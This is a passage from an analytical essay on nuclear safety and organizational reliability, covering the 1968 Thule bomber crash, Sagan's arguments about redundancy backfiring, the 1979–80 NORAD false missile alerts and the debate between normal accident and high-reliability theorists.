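By 1968, NORAD had three ways to learn whether the station at Thule had survived: a direct radio link, a radio link relayed by the B-52 that SAC still had watching Thule, and a bomb alarm. The alarm's sensors were meant to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion and turn a light at the command posts red before the blast destroyed the sensors. A yellow light meant only that a sensor had lost contact. But during the blackout in the northeastern United States in November 1965, circuit errors turned the lights for two cities red, and the Office of Emergency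 Planning's command center went on full alert.

On 21 January 1968 a B-52, call sign HOBO 28, was carrying four hydrogen bombs on a 24-hour flight. The Air Force's own account, USAF Nuclear Safety's *Project Crested Ice* (1970), says the emergency began about five hours after takeoff. The cabin was cold, so the copilot switched to an emergency source of very hot air. A crew member then smelled burning rubber. The navigator searched the lower compartment twice before finding a fire behind a metal box, and emptied both extinguishers without putting it out. The pilot reported the fire by radio and asked to land at Thule. Soon after the descent began, the aircraft lost all electrical power and the pilot ordered everyone out. Six of the seven men survived. The pilotless bomber passed over the base and hit the sea ice about seven miles away.

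The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation argues that if there had been one, the bomb alarm would have shown red and both radio links would have gone dead. NORAD expected those same signals if a Soviet missile destroyed the station. Nobody was likely to guess that the aircraft sent to check on the radar had caused all three, particularly because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. *Thule 1968*, an account by the aviation company MiGFlug, states that SAC had kept this mission secret from the civilian authorities.

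Sagan therefore counted the bomber as both a safeguard and a new hazard. It protected NORAD against a broken telephone line, but it also created a way for all three links to fail together. A crash nearby was plausible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving Air Force aircraft and nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968, or more than one a year. A crew in trouble nearby would also try to land at Thule, so an emergency would tend to bring the bombs closer to the radar.

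Such an explosion would not necessarily have led to war. It would probably have been much smaller than the bomb's full yield, and people at a base seven miles away might have been able to report what had happened. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says the crew had no time to contact SAC headquarters, but someone on the ground knew of the fire from the pilot's radio call. Officers could also have checked the warning radars in Alaska and England and waited to see whether more explosions followed. The danger would have been much greater if the bomber had exploded on the base during a crisis.

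### What one-point-safe design contributed

An implosion bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze its core evenly from all sides. In a one-point-safe design, an explosion that starts at a single point, as it might in a crash, squeezes the core too unevenly to produce a significant nuclear yield. One-point safety mattered more once the United States adopted sealed-pit weapons, which keep the core permanently inside. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in the 1950s that a crash could set off the explosives in such a weapon and scatter plutonium.

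*The Marshal's Baton* (Christensen 2009), a Danish study of 348 declassified documents, quotes a Strategic Air Command report written six days after the Thule crash. The report found "convincing evidence" that the explosives in at least three of the warheads had detonated. Christensen undertook the study after the BBC reported that a fourth bomb lay intact under the ice, and the study rejects that claim.

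Sources disagree about how reliable the design was. According to the Air Force account, it "precluded any nuclear reaction", while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that one-point safety "could not be guaranteed" at the time. The crash cannot settle this, because even if each detonation had carried a 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear explosion, there would have been about a 73 percent chance that none of the three caused one. Still, the barrier that held was deliberately engineered, which high-reliability theorists can fairly count in their favor. It also did not depend on anyone in NORAD interpreting the signals correctly.

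### Three ways a safeguard can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that extra guards could make those facilities less secure and described three ways redundancy can backfire.

One problem is common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables several components at once. In passages reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan asks how many engines an airliner should have if 40 percent of engine failures destroy all the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and any one engine can keep the aircraft flying, a single-engine aircraft would be lost 1,000 times in a million flights. A second engine would reduce the losses to about 800, but a third would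 raise them to about 1,200. Boeing used a similar analysis when it decided to give its 777 two engines.

The engineer Ted Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasized such pitfalls. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures that share an outside cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747. A fifth engine would not have helped, but it would not have made the ash more dangerous either. An engine that can catch fire and destroy its neighbors, however, adds a new danger. The failure at the Colorado relay station was an outside cause common to all the telephone lines, while the bomber over Thule was more like the burning engine.

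Sagan's second mechanism is shirking. Unlike a spare pump, a guard who knows that others are on duty may pay less attention. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this explains why more than 100 reviewers missed the upside-down switches that apparently caused NASA's Genesis spacecraft to crash. He may be right, but ten reviewers might have missed them too. On the aircraft carriers, extra listeners seemed to make mistakes easier to catch, but those listeners had daily practice that warning officers lack.

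The last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to a safeguard by taking more risks. Sagan's main example is the Challenger space shuttle, whose booster joints each had two rubber O-rings. Managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a second ring would seal the joint if the first did not. The cold stiffened both rings. The managers' later testimony is good evidence that the backup influenced their decision, though it does not rule out the pressure from above that Perrow emphasized. In nuclear warning, the corresponding danger is that leaders who trust their sensors will be more willing to keep missiles ready for launch on warning.

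Norman adds that dedicated workers will bypass a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs, as the airmen at Malmstrom did in 1962.

### How large are these effects?

Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) centers its reply on this omission. Sagan's model of shirking starts with a guard who is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, two guards succeed 84 percent of the time, five succeed 56 percent of the time, and six never succeed.

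Bunn assumed instead that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.85, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there well beyond 15 guards. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and people with experience of securing them evidently do not expect a handful of guards to be useless. But neither he nor Sagan had data to show which curve was right.

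Bunn also pointed out that extra people can make each person more effective. Guards who might run from a fight they expect to lose may stand their ground as part of a stronger force. One traitor is a disaster in a group of five guards but may not matter much in a group of twenty. A larger force can also follow a two-person rule, so that nobody is alone with something dangerous. That rule has the same drawback as requiring two sensors to agree, since either person can block a necessary action.

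Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. One guard usually cannot do the whole job, so a second is often a necessary part of the force rather than a spare. The objection applies less to Sagan's argument about warning, because one radar can detect a missile without help from another.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them. The simulated facilities start with eight guards where they need ten, and managers hire more whenever security seems too low. Without side effects, security recovers. Ghaffarzadegan then added the mechanisms separately and together:

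- **Common-mode failure:** When the guards outnumber those whom managers can supervise, terrorists find it easier to infiltrate the force. Security improves at first and then falls, and managers respond by hiring still more guards.
- **Shirking:** On its own, this wastes money but does not reduce security. Combined with infiltration, it makes the decline worse, because managers hire more people to make up for the lost effort.
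- **Overcompensation:** Managers who feel secure open more risky facilities. This alone does not make security collapse, but it uses up the safety margin and leaves the system vulnerable to infiltration.

When managers expanded supervision along with the guard force, security stayed close to the desired level. These results depend on numbers that Ghaffarzadegan assumed, such as a 30 percent drop in effectiveness when a force is a fifth larger than normal. They show that Sagan's argument is coherent and that common-mode failure causes most of the damage, but they cannot show how large the effects are at any real facility.

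Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Warning centers could run similar tests by feeding crews simulated tracks, but they would need separate equipment because a test tape helped cause the Moorestown alert. In a 2017 talk published as CISAC's *Insider Threats*, Sagan said that the exchange had made both men realize how little good empirical work existed on insiders, and they went on to produce a book together. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* includes one of their cases. Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of the guards killed her. The case proves that protectors can become the threat, but not that having fewer bodyguards would have been safer.

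### When another check is worth having

Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, give a rule for deciding whether to add a second unit. Let *p* be the chance that one unit succeeds, *V* the value of success and *C* the cost of a unit. One unit is worth *pV* − *C*. Two independent units, if only one has to succeed, are worth (2 − *p*)*pV* − 2*C*, so the second is worth adding if (1 − *p*)*pV* is greater than *C*. When *p* is 0.9, the second unit adds 9 percent of *V* before subtracting its cost, and when *p* is 0.99 it adds about 1 percent. A backup is worth less when the first unit is already reliable, but 1 percent of *V* may still be a lot if success means avoiding a nuclear war.

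A second unit helps more if it tends to work when the first fails. Blanken and Lepore's example is an army that attacks tanks from both the air and the ground, since winter storms keep aircraft from flying and spring mud stops vehicles. For the same reason, it helps to combine satellites with radars, and comparisons between different sensors did expose the false alerts of 1979 and 1980. A second copy of the same sensor or program adds much less. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains that software is especially prone to shared failures. Such failures would also limit the value of an AI system added as a check if it relied on the same data as the other systems.

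The formula includes the cost of a backup but not the damage the backup might do. For the bomber over Thule, *C* should include the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm a crash could cause. An unarmed aircraft with a radio could have made the same check without carrying anything that could destroy the station. SAC probably used an armed bomber because it already had bombers in the air, so the extra check seemed to add almost no expense.

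## Did the US warning system learn from its false alerts?

Between October 1979 and June 1980, the American warning system gave five false missile warnings. A radar in Oregon tracked a missile that did not exist, test data made NORAD's screens show a massive Soviet attack, and one faulty component caused three more false warnings within ten days. High-reliability theorists would expect the people running such a system to find and correct the causes. Sagan expected officials to blame a part or a person and play down faults in the design.

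NORAD corrected most of the faults that investigators identified, but usually only after the faults had caused an alert. In one case, its own staff had already asked for the fix.

### Many alarms and few records

Officers had to sort out doubtful signals every day. Senators Hart and Goldwater's counts of missile display conferences total 3,850 for the eighteen months to June 1980. Routine conferences rose from about 129 a month in 1979 to 360 a month in early 1980, and conferences about possible threats rose from 6.5 to 11.5 a month. The senators do not explain the increase. It does not show that the system was getting worse, because changes to the sensors also triggered routine conferences and officers may have become more cautious after November 1979.

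The routine conferences all began with a real detection or a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment also generated false data, but NORAD kept no records of these failures before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. High-reliability theorists recommend learning from small failures, which is hard to do without records.

### The radar at Mount Hebo

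The warning that reached Colonel Odom at four in the morning on 3 October 1979 came from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. A year later, Hart and Goldwater attributed it to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Documents published with the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) make that explanation less certain. Two days after the alert, Odom told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was "still undetermined". He reported no evidence of a malfunction and said further investigation had made a falling object look "less probable". The radar's software was supposed to distinguish falling objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might never be known.

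Investigators may have settled the matter later, but Hart and Goldwater mention no doubt. People would also have expected the explanation to be a falling object, because another radar had reported one as a threat, with high confidence, a few weeks earlier.

The Air Force dealt with the problem by replacing the radar, the FSS-7, which Odom called the "Fuzzy-7". According to GAO, the Air Force's inspector general reviewed nine warning programs and judged that only two had failed, the FSS-7 and the 427M. He found no primary cause for the FSS-7's poor performance. The 427M was the computer system at the center of NORAD's next three publicized alerts.

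### Test data on the live screens

The 427M had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use standard military command computers, which were poorly suited to processing warnings as they arrived. GAO auditors reported in 1978 that the computers lacked capacity, so NORAD had postponed 49 missile warning requirements. In September 1979, the Air Force nonetheless accepted the system, which GAO called deficient.

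Two months later, on 9 November, NORAD was using the 427M both to process live warnings and to test new software. Part of a simulated Soviet attack crossed from the test into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated". In March 1980 General James Hartinger still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure.

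The screens showed 1,400 missiles, more than 200 of them launched from submarines. The data also went automatically to command centers elsewhere in the United States, Canada and Britain. But the warning satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. In a memo to Carter that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that staff at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute, because they received some sensor data directly. Brown wrote that a firm conclusion was reached in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a time of eight minutes for NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.

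Before then, ten interceptors had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. However, PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that Minuteman missile crews received preliminary launch warnings, which is closer to Perrow's account of missiles on low-level alert. Both Brown's assurance and the PBS report could be true if crews received a warning without a formal change in readiness, but the available documents do not settle this.

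When Senator Hart asked why NORAD had been testing software on a live warning computer, officers told him their request for a separate one had been refused for "lack of funds". After the alert, the government funded a test center, and officials completed the approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The $16 million center, located outside the mountain, began operating on 29 September 1980.

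Separating test equipment electrically and physically from the live system was a good remedy, because it keeps test data out even if nobody knows how the data got in the first time. But NORAD's staff had recognized the hazard before the accident, and the separation came only afterward, which makes this a clear case of learning by trial and error.

Brown was too confident about the interim measures. He told Carter that the possibility of a repeat had been "eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating and warning everyone concerned. This safeguard still relied on people following a rule. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on the memo that the event was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard about it immediately. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called Brown's account "an unbelievable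 fuzzy-ball" and complained that it was impossible to work out what had happened.

### How zeros became missiles

Perrow had compared the next fault with the relief valve light at Three Mile Island. A failed chip randomly replaced zeros with 2s in the missile counts of test messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. The counts had four digits, so a single 2 could mean 2, 20, 200 or 2,000 missiles, depending on its position.

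The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes all three episodes. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Staff recognized the error and NORAD began investigating, but the equipment stayed in use.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, seconds later, 200. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screens showed nothing for the first twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed.

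NORAD's own screens showed no attack, because they received their information by a different route. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and the command posts' screens showed different attacks. Staff at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Standard procedure for such a conference, however, included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. This is a small example of the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind, because a step meant to end the incident also launched an aircraft.

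NORAD's engineers then installed a "software trap" to catch the error if it happened again, and set the computers up as they had been on 3 June. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June. The trap did not catch it in time, SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, and crews started their engines again.

Engineers reproduced the fault to find its cause while the equipment was still connected to SAC. Reproducing a fault is good practice, and they may have had few other ways to find an intermittent one. But only a day earlier, Carter had read a fact sheet, now published by the National Security Archive, which promised that all testing and corrective work was moving to a separate computer. That system was not ready, and NORAD used the live one despite the lesson of November.

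The diagnosis was a little less certain than the story of the 46-cent chip suggests. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside this. Laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins, and the contractor Ford Aerospace concluded that the fault was in the chip itself.

### Did the forces react more calmly?

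The responses to the three main alerts differed:

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interceptors** | Ten took off | None took off | None took off |
| **SAC bomber crews** | No change in alert, according to Brown | Started engines | Some started engines |
| **President's airborne command post** | Took off without the president | Taxied into position and waited | Did not move |
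| **Highest conference** | Threat assessment | Threat assessment | Missile display |

The interceptors stayed on the ground in June, but it is doubtful that this shows "something had been learned" since November, as the National Security Archive infers. NORAD controlled the interceptors, and its own screens never showed an attack that month. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a NORAD officer's chronology, notes that the false data did not trigger any of NORAD's alarms. NORAD's officers therefore had much less reason to launch fighters than they had in November, regardless of what they had learned.

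The president's airborne command post is only slightly better evidence that the system learned. After the November false alert, Brown told Carter that officials were reviewing the rules for launching such aircraft. When a Soviet training launch led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980, the aircraft began to roll, according to Odom, but the conference ended after five minutes. On 3 June it taxied into position for takeoff, but by then the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold there. The clear screens explain that order at least as well as any new rules do, and the Pacific Command's aircraft took off anyway.

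The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo Odom wrote on 6 June, confirms that officers handled that day's alert without a threat assessment conference. This supports Hart and Goldwater's count of four such conferences over GAO's count of five, and suggests that duty officers had learned from the alert three days earlier. According to Budura's chronology, they called the lower-level conference within two minutes and ended it about two minutes later.

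SAC was slower to change. Its duty controller had orders to alert the bombers on any sign of attack, even though the command post also received data directly from some sensors. After 6 June, under most conditions, the controller first had to compare those data with NORAD's message. Budura adds that SAC would wait for direct sensor data or for NORAD to express enough confidence in the warning. This was probably the most valuable change, because it applied to false messages from any source. It also left crews less time to escape a real attack, when they would have only minutes, so the officers who wrote the earlier rule had a reason for it.

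### The call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alerts is usually dated to 9 November 1979, but it may belong to a different night. In his 1996 memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three that morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

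Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of night much better because the June alert began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. A document that the National Security Archive published in 2020 also places Odom on that night's conference call, which he described as "eerie". The 2,200 figure is closer to the numbers on SAC's screens in June than to the 1,400 missiles of November.

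The June date is therefore more likely, but it makes the story harder to reconcile with Hart and Goldwater's account. They found that the command posts had recognized the data as false within minutes, whereas Gates says Brzezinski believed a growing attack was under way. Gates was recalling what Brzezinski had told him, so the details are weak evidence of how close Carter came to receiving a false warning. If the call took place roughly as Gates described, the doubts of officers in the command posts were slow to reach the White House.

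### Blame and repair

Sagan argued that the false warnings were symptoms of "more serious problems" in the design of the command system. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or the wrong tape, and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

Officials' public statements give this argument considerable support. On 7 June 1980 Brown told Carter privately that the latest incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". A week later, in suggested answers to press questions, he proposed saying that human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated". In *TNF* (1979), a cable to NATO posts, the State Department told allies that the interceptors had taken off in November because of an earlier alert. Sagan found that there had been no earlier alert. Marshall Shulman, the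 State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, warned in a memo held by the National Security Archive that such false alerts were not rare and that there was "complacency" about handling them.

In July 1980 a presidential aide, Stuart Eizenstat, proposed a White House study of accidental nuclear war. Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, argued against it. He reasonably objected that the Defense Department had already done a large study. He also feared that a White House study would reduce public confidence and start debates about weaknesses in command and communications, "debates we cannot win". Since he expected to lose those debates, he presumably knew of some weaknesses.

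Officials were less defensive in private, and the repairs went well beyond replacing a chip. Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the "mysteries" of this and earlier incidents had led the Pentagon to order a major review by outside experts. Engineers changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning and a wrong digit could not turn it into one. They gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded when it sent a real warning. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect corruption. Technicians corrected wiring errors found in an audit of more than 400 circuits.

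These repairs changed the design, and even the Pentagon's explanation of the June alerts mentioned "faulty message design" alongside the chip. Sagan's criticism therefore fits what officials told outsiders better than what the engineers did. High-reliability theorists can reasonably cite the repairs as an example of people finding a fault, containing it and removing a whole class of errors.

But the theory explains less well why these weaknesses survived until 1980. People could have seen that a test message should not look like an attack, and that NORAD should be able to see what it was sending, without foreseeing the failure of a particular chip. GAO judged that the November and June failures were preventable. That also counts against calling them normal accidents in Perrow's strict sense, which requires that people had tried hard to be safe. They fit better with the later explanation that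 Perrow and Sagan shared, that budgets and competing priorities keep organizations from acting on what they know.

Sagan also warned that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. An overlap with a test was unlikely. Brown mentioned about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If a test flight and a false alert each last half an hour, the chance that they will overlap is about 1 in 160 for each alert, and most test launches did not head toward North America. A crisis was the greater danger because officers would have been more inclined to believe what their screens showed.

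Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after staff had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one. A display of outgoing messages would help with both problems, but neither has a purely technical solution. The new procedures are also hard to judge from outside. An assistant secretary sent Brown a memo about a conference call that explained them to the commands, but censors still withheld the details when they released more of the memo in January 2025.

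### False warnings after 1980

GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that NORAD had addressed the earlier problems but that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers and those at other command posts still processed data differently. The central command post was still waiting for a power supply that would keep its computers running through an outage, although auditors had been asking for more reliable power since before the 1980 alerts. According to GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989), the Air Force had spent almost eight years on five programs to modernize the system without putting any phase of them into operation.

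Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 but did not put forces on alert. If he is right, NORAD and SAC became better at containing false warnings than at preventing them.

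## How did high-reliability scholars reply, and can the dispute be settled?

High-reliability theorists can count the American warning system's record after 1980 as a success, because officers caught the false warnings. Normal accident theorists can answer that the system still produced them and that officers may eventually miss one. In 1994, scholars argued over how to interpret such evidence in four articles on *The Limits of Safety* in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*.

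The Berkeley researchers complained mainly that Sagan had misdescribed them, and they were partly right. Nobody has settled the wider dispute, largely because neither side defined its claims precisely enough for evidence to count against them.

### The 1994 exchange

La Porte first replied in "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, La Porte denied that the two bodies of work competed and described his group's research as a follow-up to Perrow's. Bourrier also writes that Sagan was the first to present the two as contradictory, calling one "optimistic" and the other "pessimistic".

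Perrow did not accept La Porte's attempt at reconciliation. In the subtitle of his article, he called Sagan's book "the enhancement of a theory of accidents", meaning his own theory, and he disputed that high-reliability theory had grown out of that theory. He also accused the Berkeley researchers of "going native", meaning that they had become so close to the people they studied that they lost their objectivity.

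La Porte and Rochlin answered Perrow in a joint rejoinder. Rochlin had worried about misunderstandings for some time. In 1993, in a passage Bourrier quotes, he called the label "high-reliability organization" unfortunate because it implied "some absolute, and static, standard of performance". The group had meant to judge how well people managed a demanding technology from day to day.

Sagan's article, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", came last. Its title refers to the argument about conflicting interests that he had added to Perrow's theory in the book.

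### Did Sagan attack a theory that nobody held?

The Berkeley researchers had good grounds for objecting to the word "optimistic". Rochlin and colleagues, summarizing their study of aircraft carriers, described the idea that accidents in such systems are normal as "well grounded in experience as in theory", so they did not believe that good management abolishes accidents. They also regarded the organizations they studied as exceptional and, according to Bourrier, never considered NASA a high-reliability organization. The claim that rich and disciplined nuclear commands ought to be highly reliable was Sagan's inference, not their finding.

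But Bourrier also doubts that Sagan invented the controversy. The group's papers had already discussed Perrow's arguments and tried to build a different framework. In 1988 Roberts remarked, rather provocatively, that Perrow looked at organizations as an engineer would. Sagan also did not portray his opponents as naive. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, he wrote that their theory did not depend on a belief in perfect rationality.

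The complaint is therefore fair for the predictions about leaders' priorities and trial-and-error learning, which did not match La Porte's views, but not for others, because the researchers did credit overlapping checks, local authority and constant training with keeping carriers safe. If those practices explain the carriers' record, it is reasonable to ask whether they also work in a bomber command. La Porte could reply that his group never made claims about bomber commands. That would clear the group of error, but its research would then give no reason to feel reassured about nuclear weapons, and Sagan wanted to challenge that reassurance.

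### Do the theories ask different questions?

La Porte's view that his work followed on from Perrow's is easy to defend in general terms, because Perrow asked why certain systems must eventually fail and the Berkeley group asked how some organizations delay failure for so long. Perrow compared system accidents to death, and studying people who live to a hundred does not contradict the claim that everyone dies.

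The questions are harder to separate when someone has to decide what to do about a dangerous technology. A yearly risk of 1 in 100 and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 both mean an accident will happen sooner or later. Over a century, though, the first gives a 63 percent chance of at least one accident and the second a 1 percent chance. If good practice can lower the risk from the first figure to the second, Perrow's case for abandoning a technology is much weaker, even if he is right that an accident is inevitable.

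The theories also disagree about whether an organization can be centralized and decentralized at once. Perrow argued that none can. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, summarizes the high-reliability reply that leaders centralize the premises of decisions so that people lower down can safely make the decisions themselves. Rules and training would be examples of such premises.

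Leveson and colleagues point out a limit to this answer. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may stop a landing, but this authority covers only a choice that is almost always safe, because the sky around the ship is usually empty. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. No pilot or controller could have solved that problem alone, because it required changing the procedures or the runway layout. The carrier example shows that central and local control can coexist where one choice is nearly always safe, but nuclear warning has no choice that is nearly always safe.

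Perrow's charge that the high-reliability researchers had gone native has some basis. La Porte had been an attack pilot in the Marine Corps, and the team learned jobs aboard the ships it studied. People with that experience might well come to admire the crews. But the team also reported the Navy's faults, including shortened training. Perrow and Sagan, for their part, relied mostly on documents written after something had gone wrong, which contain little about ordinary days.

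Bourrier's own research suggests a better method of comparing several organizations that do the same job. She observed work at four nuclear power plants, including Diablo Canyon, one of the Berkeley cases. Workers often adjusted procedures informally at some plants but rarely at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant was organized. She considers it still an open question which adjustments made the plants safer.

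### Can either theory be proved wrong?

Normal accident theory does not predict when an accident will happen, and it excludes accidents caused by carelessness, so almost no outcome can count against it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins took such exclusions furthest. According to Bourrier, he concluded that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident and doubted that any accident could be, which she finds leaves readers "quite lost".

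*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, lists the related objection that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test. It also applies both ideas to a fatal train collision at Åsta in Norway. The railway was tightly coupled, since trains cannot swerve, but its interactions were mostly linear and people had warned of such an accident. The reviewers could not make a strong case that it was a system accident. This counts slightly in the theory's favour, because it shows that people applying Perrow's concepts sometimes conclude that an accident does not fit.

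High-reliability theory has a similar weakness. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote a test that Roberts proposed in 1990, which counts an organization as highly reliable if it has avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. A plant with 100 such occasions a day would get through 30,000 of them in ten months, so it could have a catastrophe every year and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other risky activities.

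Near misses raise a harder problem, which Sagan called a Catch-22. High-reliability theorists are right, up to a point, to count each caught error as evidence of effective safeguards. Suppose one organization stops 99 percent of dangerous errors and another stops 90 percent. The first is about 2.6 times as likely as the second to stop ten errors in a row, and about 117 times as likely to stop fifty in a row.

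But the same list is evidence that errors are common, and the total risk depends on both how often errors occur and how often they are stopped. An organization that stops 99 percent of 1,000 errors lets ten through, while one that stops 90 percent of 20 errors lets two through. The calculation also gives every near miss equal weight. We can learn a lot about officers from fifty false alerts they dismissed within two minutes, but almost nothing about what a president would do if the officers failed. Sagan answered that individual good sense and luck had stopped many of the errors he found. His answer is strongest for the few errors that got past several safeguards.

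In a footnote, Perrow admitted that his chart might be circular and suggested that, to make his theory testable, researchers would have to examine systems he had not included, using "more rigorous concepts". Leveson and colleagues compare the chart with accident records and find a poor match. Nuclear weapons have never detonated by accident and airlines have very few crashes, although both are in the chart's most dangerous corner. Mining is elsewhere on the chart but kills many people.

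This comparison is not quite fair. Perrow expected certain systems to have more accidents of one type, caused by combinations of failures that nobody foresaw, and most mining deaths may have simpler causes. A fair test would have to sort accidents by type first. But Leveson and colleagues observe that Perrow's system accidents differ from his component failure accidents only in whether anyone could have anticipated the sequence. Investigators have to judge that after the accident, when nearly everything looks foreseeable.

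### Attempts to combine the theories

In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Rijpma (1997) tried to break the deadlock by examining how complexity and coupling affect the practices meant to improve reliability, and how those practices affect complexity and coupling. An extra check, for instance, may catch errors but make a system harder to understand. Rijpma found that the two theories sometimes conflict and sometimes reach similar conclusions about the same event, and that each could borrow from the other. This conclusion is sensible, but it does not predict whether such a check will do more good than harm in a given system. Rijpma's second review of the debate, in 2003, was titled "From Deadlock to Dead End".

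Another proposal, made by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues in 2009, is that the theories appear to disagree because they look at accidents at different points in time. On this view, an organization can do a great deal to prevent an accident while small faults are still accumulating, but much less after the faults have begun to interact. Shrivastava and colleagues still thought that neither theory could be refuted, and their proposal was not meant to fix that.

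Some accidents do seem to follow this pattern. SINTEF describes the 2004 blowout on Snorre A, an oil platform off Norway, where a system that looked fairly simple in the morning became tightly coupled and very complex. The engineers who planned the work on one of the platform's wells did not think it especially complex or dangerous. After the crew lost control of the well, gas came up through the seabed around the platform. The crew needed heavy drilling mud to plug the well, but a supply ship could have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but they had shut it down because it too could have ignited the gas. The gas could also have loosened the platform's anchoring at one corner and capsized it.

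Karl Weick had made the same point about the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977. The airport was crowded, the aircraft were very large for it and visibility was poor, so the controllers faced a more complex and tightly coupled system than usual. Misunderstandings over the radio made the situation worse. The missile-warning radars of October 1962 fit this account well, because their crews stopped getting their usual notice of satellites during the crisis.

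This is probably the most useful way to combine the theories, because it explains how an organization can be reliable for years and then lose control within an hour. But unless someone can measure complexity and coupling as they change, it also lets both sides be right about every accident, since high-reliability theory can explain the years before and normal accident theory the last hour.

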